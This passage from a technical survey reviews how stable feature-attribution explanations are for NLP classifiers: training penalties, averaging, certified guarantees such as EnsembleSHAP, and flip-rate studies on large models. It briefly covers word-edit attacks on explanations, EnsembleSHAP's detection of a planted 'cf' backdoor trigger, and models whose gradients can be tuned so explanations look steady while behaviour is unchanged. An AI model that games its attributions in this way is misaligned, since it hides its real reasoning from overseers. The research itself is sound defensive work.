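When Li and colleagues removed the two smoothing terms from the method, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness on SST fell from 0.52 to 0.17. Removing the explanation term instead lowered it only to 0.44. If these scores can be trusted, most of the benefit comes from making the model smoother, and little comes from training it to match an explanation.

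REGEX also made explanations agree more between retrained models. Li and colleagues trained four copies that differed only in their random starting weights and compared the top quarter of tokens, scored by attention weights multiplied by their gradients. The average Jaccard index over the six pairs was 0.49, up from 0.36 with ordinary training. They describe this as better robustness, but they did not attack the explanations with word edits, so it is unclear whether REGEX helps against them.

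### Teaching a model which words should matter

The image version of FAR let developers supply the explanation that the model should match, instead of using the model's own explanation of the unedited input. Attribution priors apply a similar idea to text. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025), from December 2025, trains a small classifier to agree with scores that come largely from a bigger language model:

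$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(s, y) + \beta\, \|a^{\text{prior}} - a^{\text{self}}\|^2$$

Here $a^{\text{self}}$ is the small model's own Integrated Gradients attribution, and $a^{\text{prior}}$ is the target.

Choosing the target is difficult because the study's classifiers sort requests to a digital assistant or a bank by what the user wants, and many classes share keywords. LIME may highlight "alarm" both for requests to set an alarm and for requests to check one, so matching its scores wouldn't help the classifier tell them apart. The study therefore gives Llama-3-8B the request and the full list of classes, masks random words, and measures how the probability of the correct class changes. Including the full list should make the language model give more weight to "check". The final target combines these scores with LIME scores from the same language model and Integrated Gradients scores from an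 ordinary small classifier.

On Banking77, a set of customer questions in 77 classes, a RoBERTa classifier trained on the full data improved in every respect:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on edited questions | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 70.3% | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| Combined prior | 93.5% | 85.0% | 68.2 | 24.0 |

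With only five training examples per class, the gains were mostly smaller. Accuracy on edited requests rose from 62.4% to 70.6% on HWU64, which covers everyday requests to an assistant, and from 71.7% to 74.7% on Clinc150, which has 150 classes.

"Robust" in the study's title refers to predictions. GPT-4o edited the questions by adding keywords from a different class or replacing the original ones, and the study measured whether the classifier still gave the right answer. It didn't measure whether the highlights stayed in place. The keywords also came from the same procedure that produced part of the training target, so the test favours the method. If an edit replaces the words that show what a customer wants, the original label may no longer be correct.

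Using a prior to make a small model's highlights resemble a larger model's may also make them more plausible without making them more faithful. The higher removal scores are some evidence that the classifier does rely more on the highlighted words, although the same difficulty of comparing different models applies.

### What a steadier explanation could conceal

Any method that trains on explanations can succeed in two ways. The model may come to rely on the same words before and after an edit, as its developers want, or it may make its predictions as it did before and adjust only its gradients so that the attribution doesn't change. The second outcome is possible in principle, because Wang and colleagues, in the work described at the start, steered a text classifier's gradients towards chosen words while leaving nearly all its predictions unchanged. They did so on purpose, but a penalty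 on changes in attribution rewards the same result.

Ivankay and colleagues didn't check which of these happened with FAR. They say they examined only the robustness of explanations and assumed, without testing, that the attributions reflect the model's behaviour to some extent. The transfer to attention weights makes it less likely that FAR only adjusted the gradients, since attention doesn't use gradients, but attention was already fairly steady. LIME would be a better test because it runs the model on actual words. Steadier LIME explanations from the FAR-trained model, after allowing for sampling noise, would be good evidence that the model had changed how it uses the words.

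Yoo and Qi report that adversarial training with A2T improved LIME's scores on a removal test, but they didn't attack the explanations. Neither did Li and colleagues or the study of attribution priors. To test both resistance to attack and removal scores, an experiment could train the same classifier with and without FAR, attack its explanations with replacements from a source that training never used, and compare each version's removal scores with those of random highlights on the same model.

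## Averaged explanations and proven guarantees of stability

Developers can also make highlights more stable without retraining the model by showing the average of many attributions. An average is usually harder to change than a single attribution, but an edit could still change it substantially. Ruling that out requires a certified guarantee, and each existing guarantee for text covers a narrower property than one might expect.

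### Averaging over noisy copies of the text

SmoothGrad, a common averaging method, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages their saliency maps. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, describe it as a way to filter noise out of the map. For text, the noise $\xi_n$ goes into the word vectors, and the attribution becomes

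$$\bar{a}(X) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} a(X + \xi_n)$$

The toy classifier from earlier, which outputs the highest negativity score in the text, shows why the average gradient changes less. Replacing "dull" (0.9) with "boring" (1.1) lowers the gradient for "tedious" (1.0) from 1 to 0. If we instead average the gradient over copies of the text, with noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to every score, "dull" has the highest score in some copies of the original. The average gradient for "tedious" is then 0.64 before the edit and 0.36 after it, a change of 0.28 instead of 1.

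Averaging helps only if the noise is about as large as the effect of the edit. With a standard deviation of 0.02, "tedious" ranks first in practically every noisy copy of the original text and practically none of the edited text, so averaging doesn't bring the two explanations closer. Noise this large is a problem for text because word vectors are far apart. Noise large enough to smooth over a word replacement mostly produces vectors that don't correspond to any word, so the explanation depends heavily on how the model treats inputs that no text can produce.

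Averaging also blurs the explanation. If the second word scored only 0.8, small changes to it would not affect the output, but with noise of 0.2 its average gradient would still be 0.24. The averaged gradient correctly describes a smoothed version of the model, but it is less informative than the plain gradient about which word set this particular output.

### Averaging over several explanation methods

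Rieger and Hansen's own proposal is to average different explanation methods instead of noisy copies. They scale each method's scores to sum to 1 and take the mean. Suppose that a true explanation $a^*$ exists. If $a^{(j)}$ is the attribution from method $j$ and there are $J$ methods, then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} \|a^{(j)} - a^*\|^2 = \|\bar{a} - a^*\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|a^{(j)} - \bar{a}\|^2$$

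The left side is the typical error of a single method. The last term measures how much the methods disagree and can't be negative, so the average is never worse than the typical method, though it can easily be worse than the best one. For the toy review, Integrated Gradients gives the two words 1.0 and 0, and the Shapley calculation gives them 0.55 and 0.45. If the Shapley values were the true explanation, they would have no error, while the average would have a squared error of 0.10, half the typical error of 0.20.

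A similar limit applies to movement. If an edit moves method $j$'s scores by $\Delta a^{(j)}$, the average moves by at most

$$\|\Delta \bar{a}\| \le \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|\Delta a^{(j)}\|$$

When "boring" replaces "dull", the scaled score of "tedious" falls by 1.0 under Integrated Gradients and by about 0.1 under Shapley values. Their average falls by 0.55, and the top word still changes. A user who wanted only stability would do better to use Shapley values alone.

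In practice, averaging can help more than this limit implies, because an edit that moves one method's highlights may leave another's unchanged or move them elsewhere. Rieger and Hansen tested this on 100 photographs with an attacker who knew the network's weights and the exact mixture of methods, and who tried to make one picture's explanation resemble another's. The attack still changed the average of three methods, but less than it changed any of the three alone or Integrated Gradients. Attacks aimed at one method also transferred poorly to another, so a defender could gain some protection by keeping the choice of method secret or picking one at random.

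All of these experiments used images. Averaging may help with text, since Ivankay and colleagues found that word edits prepared against one explanation method disturbed others less strongly. But the edits still disturbed them, and methods that all use the same gradients probably fail together quite often. Scaling the scores to sum to 1 also causes trouble when words count both for and against a prediction. If one method's scores are 0.5 and −0.4, dividing by their sum turns them into 5 and −4, and that method dominates the average.

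Averaging didn't seem to make explanations less faithful, at least on images. In the earlier paper *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) removed image regions in order of importance and scored how quickly the output fell. The average beat the best single method on four of five networks, by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and tied with it on the fifth. A variant that lowers the scores of regions on which the methods disagree also spread relevance more evenly over the object than SmoothGrad did. Rieger and Hansen count this as an improvement because it fits the intuition that a classifier uses context and not only a bird's beak. That argument rests on plausibility, and the even spread would be a mistake if a network did rely only on the beak.

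### Counting the votes that one edit can change

The simplest way to prove a limit on the damage that any text edit of a given size can do is to combine the model's predictions on many masked copies of the text. A program masks a random 80% of the words in each copy, classifies every copy, and returns the most common class.

Take a text of 20 words, so that each copy keeps 4. Any given word appears in a fifth of the copies, and an attacker who replaces it can't affect the rest. If 75% of the copies vote "Negative" and 25% "Positive", the attacker has to switch at least 25% of the votes to change the result. Replacing one word reaches only 20% of them, so no single replacement can succeed, whatever the new word is and however the model works inside. Two replaced words reach

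$$1 - \binom{18}{4} \Big/ \binom{20}{4} \approx 37\%$$

of the copies, which might be enough. The guarantee therefore covers one edit and no more.

Masking more words strengthens the guarantee because each word then appears in fewer of the masked copies, but the model has to classify the text from fewer words.

### EnsembleSHAP

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, compute an attribution from these same votes. If each copy $z$ keeps $k$ of the $d$ words and $h(z)$ is the class that the model gives it, the score of word $i$ for the winning class $\hat{y}$ is

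$$a_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathbb{1}(i \in z)\,\mathbb{1}(h(z) = \hat{y})\big] = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(h(z) = \hat{y} \mid i \in z\big)$$

Each copy that votes for the winning class divides its vote equally among the words it contains. A word's score can also be written as the share of its copies that voted for the winning class, divided by the number of words. In practice, the program counts votes only over the copies that contain the word, so appearing in more copies by chance doesn't raise a word's score.

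The scores add up to the winning class's share of the vote. Wang and Jia also prove that the scores rank the words in the same order as the voting model's Shapley values, assuming the model guesses at random whenever fewer than $k$ words are present.

But the scores make poor highlights if displayed unchanged. In a 20-word text where 75% of the copies get the label "Negative", a word that makes no difference scores about 0.75/20, or 0.0375. A word whose copies all get that label scores 0.05, the highest possible. No score can fall below zero, so words that count against the prediction look like weak support for it. Wang and Jia accept this because they consider the ranking of the words more useful than the size of the scores.

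EnsembleSHAP's guarantee concerns a different attack from the one in the earlier sections. The attacker replaces up to $T$ words to change the predicted class and tries to hide the tampering by keeping the replaced words out of the explanation's highest-ranked words. The theorem gives a number $D$ such that, whichever replacements the attacker chooses, at least $D$ of the replaced words must appear among the $e$ highest-ranked words in the explanation of the edited text. The certified detection rate is $D/T$, so a rate of 0.5 for four replaced words means that at least two of them will be among the top $e$.

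The proof extends the vote count. Suppose 65% of the votes on the 20-word text are for "Negative" and 35% are for "Positive", and the attacker changes the result by replacing one word. At least 15% of all copies must have switched, and only copies containing the replaced word can switch. Since that word appears in 20% of the copies, at least three quarters of those copies now vote "Positive".

By contrast, a word that the attacker left alone appears alongside the replaced word in only 3 in 19 of its copies, so its "Positive" share can have risen by at most 16 percentage points. The replaced word must therefore outrank every word whose "Positive" share was below 59% before the attack. Unless many words started above 59%, the replaced word will be near the top of the list.

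Wang and Jia certified voting models on SST-2, IMDB and AG News with 99% confidence. They made 10,000 copies of each text and masked 80% of the words in each copy. The confidence level is necessary because the program estimates the shares from a sample. Each word appears in about 2,000 copies, so the standard error of its share is roughly one percentage point. The certified detection rate rises with the length of the list, the number of copies and the proportion of words masked, and it falls as the attacker replaces more words.

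Wang and Jia tested detection in practice by using TextFooler to change the voting model's predictions, with 1,000 copies per text. On AG News, EnsembleSHAP's ten highest-ranked words included an average of 53% of the replaced words, against 52% for Shapley values. On IMDB the figures were 29% and 24%, partly because TextFooler needed about 14 replacements per review, more than a list of ten can hold. On SST-2, Shapley values did slightly better, at 86% against 84%. EnsembleSHAP was much better at finding a planted trigger, a meaningless "cf" that the model had been trained to react to and that was inserted three times. On IMDB, its top five words included 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values.

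**Faithfulness.** Wang and Jia also deleted the highest-ranked 20% of words from 200 unedited texts per dataset and counted how often the voting model changed its prediction:

| Texts | EnsembleSHAP | Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 60.5% | 53.0% | 14.5% |
| IMDB | 74.5% | 33.0% | 9.5% |
| AG News | 41.0% | 28.0% | 3.5% |

The comparison favours EnsembleSHAP because Wang and Jia, to save computation, ran the other two methods on the underlying BERT model but scored them by their effect on the voting model, which is a different classifier. This can't fully explain LIME's very low scores, since Shapley values had the same disadvantage. LIME came first on all three datasets in Yin and colleagues' removal tests on BERT, so it would help to know more about how it was set up here. EnsembleSHAP's lead was smaller over ContextCite, which was tested in a separate run. The two tied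 at 68% on SST-2, and EnsembleSHAP led by 10 points on IMDB and 4 on AG News.

Each prediction takes 1,000 runs of BERT to collect the votes, or 10,000 for the certificate. After that, EnsembleSHAP computes the attribution in about 0.03 seconds and the certificate in less than half a second. It therefore adds little computation for a service that already uses voting to protect its predictions. Any other service would have to replace its classifier with a slower and probably less accurate one. The voting model was right on 79.0% of the SST-2 sentences, 85.5% of the IMDB reviews and 91.0% of the AG News items. Chen and Ji's BERT with ordinary training reached 93.6% on AG News, which suggests a modest loss of accuracy there, although the two test sets differ. The loss is probably larger on SST-2, where masking 80% of a typical sentence leaves the model about four words.

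### Whether votes could also certify the highlights

The theorem does not cover edits that leave the predicted class unchanged, such as replacing "press" with "hit". Wang and Jia point out that most theoretical work on robust attributions, including a recent method that certifies explanations of images pixel by pixel, deals with such edits.

Their vote count also limits the effect of these edits, though they state no theorem for this case. In the 20-word text, replacing one word can change any other word's share by at most 16 points in either direction. An unedited word with a share of 95% would therefore stay ahead of any other unedited word with a share below about 63%.

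Such gaps are rare when the model is confident. The average share over all words equals the winning class's share of the vote. If 95% of the copies vote "Negative", the average word has a share of 95% and the top word can't exceed 100%. The gap between them is at most 5 points, so a limit of 16 points can't guarantee their order. Longer texts and heavier masking would help. With 5 of 100 words left in each copy, one replacement moves another word's share by at most 4 points. But few classifiers would do well on five random words from a long review.

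### Whether the highlighted words settle the prediction

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) define stability differently in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. They reduce an attribution to its highest-scored words, for example the top quarter, and show the model only those words. The explanation is stable if the model's prediction stays the same when more of the original words are added back.

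A model that sees only the highlighted words "charming" and "funny" may call a review positive. If revealing the word "not" changes the prediction to negative, the highlighted words weren't enough to determine it. This property is closer to sufficiency, the removal measure described earlier, than to attribution robustness, because the test restores words from the original text without editing them. An explanation can pass this test and still shift to other words when someone replaces "press" with "hit". As Xue and colleagues note, an explanation that highlights the whole text passes automatically, so the test is only informative for short explanations.

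**Hard stability.** An explanation has hard stability with radius $r$ if no choice of up to $r$ additional words changes the prediction. Checking every choice is impossible for long texts, so Xue and colleagues change the classifier. Their smoothed version keeps each word with probability $\lambda$, masks the rest, and averages the class probabilities over many such copies. Revealing one more word affects only the copies that keep it, a share $\lambda$ of the total. The lead of the top class over the runner-up can therefore shrink by at most $2\lambda$ per word, which gives a guaranteed radius of

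$$r = \frac{g_A - g_B}{2\lambda}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the smoothed probabilities of the two leading classes when the model sees only the highlighted words. A lead of 0.6 with $\lambda = 0.25$ gives 1.2, so the guarantee covers one extra word.

Because the lead can't exceed 1, the radius can't exceed $1/(2\lambda)$, which is two words at $\lambda = 0.25$ and four at $\lambda = 0.125$. The masking also applies to the highlighted words. If a tweet has ten of them and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the model receives an average of 2.5 at a time. Xue and colleagues found that accuracy fell as $\lambda$ fell, though it fell less for RoBERTa than for an older image network, perhaps because RoBERTa was trained on partly masked texts.

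Their method has a considerable advantage over EnsembleSHAP because its guarantee is exact. If each word were masked independently, an exact average would require running the model on $2^n$ copies of a text with $n$ words. Xue and colleagues instead derive all the masks from a single random number, so there are only 64 different masks and the program can run the model on every masked copy. The proof still holds because it requires only that each word has a probability $\lambda$ of staying.

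The guaranteed radii are much smaller than those estimated from attacks. On photographs, attacks often had to reveal up to half of the picture before the prediction changed. The guaranteed radii are smaller because the proof must cover every model with the same $\lambda$, including models far less stable than the one being tested.

**Soft stability.** Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, relax the requirement. They ask what share of the possible additions leaves the prediction unchanged:

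$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[\, f(x \odot \alpha') \text{ and } f(x \odot \alpha) \text{ give the same class} \,\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ marks the highlighted words, $x \odot \alpha$ is the text with all other words masked, and $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ contains every selection that adds at most $r$ words to $\alpha$. Hard stability corresponds to $\tau_r = 1$.

Estimating $\tau_r$ is as simple as running an opinion poll. The program draws $N$ selections at random, runs the model on each, and reports the share that kept the class. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

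$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this requires 150 runs of the model, whatever the length of the text. An error of 0.01 would require about 15,000 runs. The method works on any classifier and doesn't require smoothing it, so accuracy doesn't suffer.

Jin and colleagues also describe a sampling test for hard stability. If at least $\ln \delta / \ln(1-\varepsilon)$ random additions are tried and all keep the class, then with confidence $1-\delta$ no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all additions would change it. With $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ both set to 0.1, 22 samples are enough. Calling this a test for hard stability is misleading, because up to one addition in ten could still change the prediction at these settings, while hard stability allows none.

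The difference matters whenever a single word can reverse the prediction. In a tweet of 40 tokens with 10 highlighted and $r = 2$, there are 466 ways to reveal at most two of the 30 hidden tokens, and 30 of them include the word "not". If revealing "not" always reverses the prediction and nothing else does, $\tau_2$ is still 94%. Most users would call that explanation stable, but an adversary who could choose which tokens to reveal would succeed every time. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may be insufficient where the stakes are high.

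The language experiments tested RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets from six tasks, such as detecting irony or hate speech, with the top quarter of tokens as the explanation. LIME and SHAP produced clearly more stable explanations than gradient-based methods on images, but the methods were harder to tell apart on RoBERTa, so soft stability gives little guidance on which one to use for text. At small radii, the older smoothing certificates were competitive with the sampled ones on RoBERTa, but only at $\lambda = 0.125$, which means masking seven words in eight.

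Mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or above, made RoBERTa's predictions more stable, and its accuracy declined only gradually. A theorem by Jin and colleagues supports the stability gain. If the unsmoothed model has a guaranteed stability rate of $1 - Q/\gamma$, the smoothed one has a guaranteed rate of $1 - \lambda Q/\gamma$, where $Q$ measures how strongly the hidden words can affect the output and $\gamma$ is the distance to the decision boundary. A guarantee of 80% therefore becomes 90% at $\lambda = 0.5$. The theorem uses the same $\gamma$ before and after smoothing, but averaging usually brings the output closer to the boundary, so the real gain may be smaller. In the experiment, the "explanation" was a random quarter of the tokens, so the result shows how the model responds to extra words and does not depend on any explanation method.

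### Smallest sets of words that fix the prediction

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, come closer to the problem of word swaps. Their explanation is a set of words $E$ that guarantees the prediction. As long as the words in $E$ stay the same, every other word can change within set limits, all at once, and the class will not change. Among all such sets, the program looks for the one with the lowest cost, normally the fewest words:

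$$E^* = \arg\min_{E} |E| \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(x') = M(x) \;\text{ for all } x' \in B_E(x)$$

where $M$ is the classifier and $B_E(x)$ contains every version of the text in which the vectors outside $E$ have moved within their limits.

The search uses a method from *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018). The program starts with an empty set and uses a verifier, a tool that can prove statements about neural networks, to check whether altering words outside the set can change the class. If it can, the verifier returns an altered input that changes the class. The final set must contain at least one of the words altered in this input, or the same alteration would still be possible. The program picks the smallest set that meets this condition for every alteration found so far, then runs the verifier again. It returns the current set once the verifier proves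 that no such alteration remains.

There may be more than one smallest set of words that guarantees a label. Suppose each word in "a tedious, dull film" could be replaced with a neutral one. Keeping "tedious" guarantees a "Negative" label in the toy classifier, because its score of 1.0 is above the threshold of 0.5. Keeping "dull" also guarantees it. The program may return either word, so a reader shouldn't conclude that the other was unimportant. *FAME* (2026), a recent method for image classifiers and other neural networks, draws a related distinction between a minimal explanation, from which nothing can be dropped, and a minimum explanation, which is the smallest of the minimal ones.

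**Edits to words and edits to vectors.** Attackers replace words and can't nudge vectors, so such proofs help against them only if the region covered includes the vectors of other words. The simplest region that La Malfa and colleagues consider, a small ball around each word's vector, may contain no other word. Their main experiments instead find each word's $k$ nearest neighbours in the vector space and use the smallest box that contains them all. A proof that covers the whole box covers every replacement by one of those neighbours, in any combination. It also covers many points that correspond to no word, so the program may add words to the explanation that no real replacement would require.

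The box still leaves out replacements outside the $k$ neighbours, such as many of the words a masked language model would suggest. The neighbours are also unusual because La Malfa and colleagues trained their vectors on the sentiment task itself, which places words with similar sentiment close together whether or not they are synonyms. The neighbours of "tedious" might include "awful" and "waste" but leave out a closer synonym.

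Even inside the box, the theorem guarantees a stable prediction but not a stable explanation. If an attacker replaces a word outside $E$ with one of its neighbours, the predicted class stays the same. But the new word has its own neighbours, so the smallest set for the edited text could differ from $E$.

La Malfa and colleagues compared their sets with Anchors, a method that looks for a few words whose presence nearly always fixes the prediction. For a small network on SST, the Anchors kept the class in 99.6% of random variations on average, but only 12.5% of the Anchors passed the verifier's test. For a convolutional network, the figures were 99.5% and 0%. This is the same gap as between soft and hard stability, measured on real text. Some of the failures may occur at points in the box that don't correspond to any word, so real replacements could probably break a smaller share of the Anchors.

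The program can also add the fewest words needed for a failed Anchor to guarantee the prediction, or search for a set that guarantees it without certain words. If no set without a film-maker's name guarantees the prediction, the name can affect the result. In one example, the box spanned 375 neighbours per word, allowing far looser changes than synonym replacement, so the finding is only a weak sign of bias.

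These proofs work only for tiny networks. La Malfa and colleagues tested classifiers with at most 20,000 parameters and five numbers per word vector, on 40 texts per dataset, each up to 100 words long. BERT has about 5,000 times as many parameters. With ball-shaped limits, the faster of their two algorithms took 8 seconds on average at a radius of 0.01 and 42 minutes at a radius of 0.1. At a radius of 0.1, the smallest explanation for "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was the entire phrase, which is provably correct but doesn't single out any words.

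### What each guarantee covers

Explanation attacks replace words to change the highlights while keeping the predicted class the same. None of the four guarantees limits how much the highlights can change under such replacements.

| Guarantee | Changes it covers | What stays true | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleSHAP | Up to $T$ replaced words that change the predicted class | At least $D$ of the replaced words are among the top $e$, with 99% confidence | Any classifier, after conversion to voting over masked copies | 79.0% on SST-2, 85.5% on IMDB, 91.0% on AG News with 80% masked |
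| Hard stability | Revealing any $r$ or fewer hidden words | The class stays the same in every case | Any classifier, after smoothing with $\lambda$ of 0.5 or less | Falls as $\lambda$ falls |
| Soft stability | Revealing up to $r$ hidden words at random | The class stays the same in an estimated share of cases, within a stated error | Any classifier, unchanged | No loss, or a small one with optional mild smoothing |
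| Smallest robust word set | Any movement of the other words' vectors within a ball or box | The class stays the same in every case | Networks of up to about 20,000 parameters | No loss from the proof, but these small networks reach only 69–89% |

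## Stability in larger language models and under ordinary noise

The attacks described so far targeted small classifiers, mostly BERT and its relatives, which have about 66 to 125 million parameters. Many companies are now moving the same tasks to generative models at least 50 times as large, often accessed through an interface that returns only text and perhaps some probabilities. The evidence on the stability of highlights for these larger models comes from random edits and ordinary paraphrases, which are much milder tests than an attack.

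### Scoring the words of a prompt

BERT is an encoder, which reads the whole text at once. Generative models such as Llama and Qwen are decoders, which predict one token at a time from the tokens before it. Explaining a decoder's output requires first choosing which part of the output to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several options, including the score of a single generated token, the probability of the whole response, and a measure of whether the answer is correct. The input units that receive attribution scores can also vary, from pieces of words to whole retrieved documents.

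If the response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has $m$ tokens, its log-probability is a sum over those tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Leave-one-out then keeps the response fixed and measures how much less likely it becomes without word $i$ of the prompt:

$$a_i = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\neg i})$$

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* explains each generated token separately, so a 200-token response has 200 attributions. One of its test prompts has a sentence about a woman returning to her village, then a sentence about photosynthesis in leaves, then a question about where photosynthesis mainly takes place. The attribution for "leaves" in the answer should fall on the second sentence.

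*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley values and gradients suit open-ended text poorly because they need a standard output format or a known correct answer. This seems too strong, since these methods can explain the log-probability of a fixed response. But that log-probability depends on the response's exact wording, so removing a word from the prompt may lower it even though the model would still give the same answer in other words.

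If an interface reports log-probabilities, a user can compute attributions from those alone, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does. Otherwise, the user can compute them from a substitute model. *AttnTrace* uses the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B to explain answers from closed models such as GPT-4o-mini. It was still effective at finding planted passages, which presumably influence both models in similar ways. But the attribution describes the substitute, so it could miss anything peculiar to the model that produced the answer.

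Classification is simpler because the prompt asks for a label, and a program compares the probabilities the model gives to each possible label as its next output.

### Six models under random edits

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Workday, a business software company, used this approach to compare four decoders with two encoders in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026). Each model classified 200 texts from each of three datasets, and a program made 18 edited versions of every text, giving 64,800 cases. For each version, the program swapped neighbouring letters, deleted letters, deleted words, shuffled nearby words, replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, or translated the text into German and back. Except for translation, the edits changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the letters or words.

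They explained every prediction with leave-one-out and measured the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the edit changed the top-ranked word:

| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
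| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 |

The average flip rate was 0.470 for the encoders and 0.125 for the decoders. Among the decoders, it fell from 0.149 at 7 to 8 billion parameters to 0.083 at 70 billion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size, because even their smallest decoder has more than 50 times as many parameters as either encoder. They suggest testing smaller decoders or larger encoders. The decoders date from 2024, so the results don't cover the strongest current models.

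They recommend the 70-billion-parameter model for audits and say it costs 636 times as much as BERT. That is exactly the ratio of the two parameter counts, so the figure looks like an estimate rather than a measurement. They also report that auditors objected to the encoders' explanations in personnel and financial compliance work, because correcting a typo could change the reason given for a risk flag.

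### How the study counts a changed top word

Word deletion produced the largest gap, with flip rates of 0.834 for encoders and 0.198 for decoders. Some of these flips are unavoidable, because if the edit deletes the top word, another word must replace it. Zhang and colleagues don't exclude such cases. The three deletion strengths average 11.7%, so random deletion should remove the top word in up to about 12% of cases. That could account for more than half of the decoders' flips, but only a small part of the encoders'.

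A more serious problem is that the study may count a flip even when the highlight stays on the same word. Its formula compares the position of the top word in the two texts, and Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they correct positions after a deletion. Without a correction, deleting a word moves every later word up one place. In a 40-word text with four words deleted at random, a randomly placed top word would change position or disappear 82% of the time. This is close to the encoders' 83.4%, although that figure is an average over texts of very different lengths.

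The decoders would have the same problem unless their top word was usually near the start of the text, which could happen because Zhang and colleagues break ties in favor of the leftmost word. Suppose a model is so confident that the probability of "positive" stays at 1.000 whichever word is missing. Every word then scores zero, so the first word ranks top both before and after the edit, and the explanation appears perfectly stable even though it contains no information.

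Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of very high confidence by counting only cases in which the label stayed the same. The encoders still had higher flip rates, at 0.47 for both, compared with 0.075 to 0.133 for the decoders. But this check keeps precisely the texts on which a model is so confident that no edit changes its answer. The decoders' higher agreement on the top five words doesn't rule out the effect either, since ties could also put the first five words at the top each time. Knowing how often ties occurred would help.

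The encoder results are also open to doubt because RoBERTa kept its original label in all 10,800 of its cases, even when the edit deleted a fifth of the words. A model not trained on the task might do this if it gave nearly every text the same label. Its leave-one-out scores would then be small fluctuations, with no word clearly scoring highest. Zhang and colleagues report neither the models' accuracy nor any training on these datasets. The comparison among decoders is therefore more informative than the comparison between decoders and encoders, though tied scores could affect it too.

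### Random synonyms and chosen synonyms

When Zhang and colleagues replaced words with randomly chosen synonyms, the top word changed in only about 2% to 3% of cases, for both encoders and decoders. The attacks also used synonyms but changed the highlights of BERT and RoBERTa considerably, partly because they searched for the most damaging ones.

The search could make an enormous difference or very little. Suppose a random edit changes the top word with a probability of 3%. If every edit to every text has an independent 3% chance, an attacker who tries 100 edits succeeds with a probability of

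$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$$

But if 3% of the texts have two nearly tied words at the top and the top word never changes in the other 97%, 100 attempts succeed no more often than one. Real texts probably fall somewhere in between, and an average over random edits can't show where.

The flip rate also counts only changes in first place, so it would miss the fall of "joint" from third to eleventh in LIME's list, for example, if the first word stayed the same. The attacks mostly used correlations, which respond to changes anywhere in the text.

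Even so, 3% is surprisingly low, given how much random synonyms lowered the correlations in earlier experiments. Retranslated texts had about the same rate, although translation into German and back normally changes a text's length and moves many of its words. Both results would make sense if the programs left many texts almost unchanged. The formula for the number of edited words rounds down, so a 5% edit changes nothing in a sentence with fewer than 20 words, and many of the film-review sentences are that short. But rounding can't explain the low rate on long reviews.

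A top word can also stay the same after an edit because the explanation method favours its position. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested classifiers based on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, and found that the plain gradient strongly favours the first token of a text. Such an explanation would often keep the same top word after an edit elsewhere in the text, regardless of which words the model relied on.

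### Comparing explanations of different reviews

A second study from 2026 found small but consistent effects of synonym replacement, using a measure that doesn't compare a text with its edited version. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, computed SHAP scores for film reviews. Their Explanation Stability Score (ESS) is the average cosine similarity between the scores of two different reviews with the same label:

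$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(A(s_i), A(s'_i)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ and $s'_i$ are the two reviews in pair $i$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. Sakib and colleagues computed ESS for the original reviews and again for what they call paraphrases, in which a program replaced words with WordNet synonyms with a probability of 20%. The results on the training texts were:

| Model | Texts | ESS, original | ESS, with synonyms | Relative fall |
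|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 | 0.135 | 0.120 | 11% |
| BERT | IMDB | 0.180 | 0.159 | 11% |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 0.160 | 0.145 | 9% |
| RoBERTa | IMDB | 0.220 | 0.200 | 9% |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | 0.0079 | 0.0067 | 15% |
| DistilBERT | IMDB | 0.0149 | 0.0129 | 13% |

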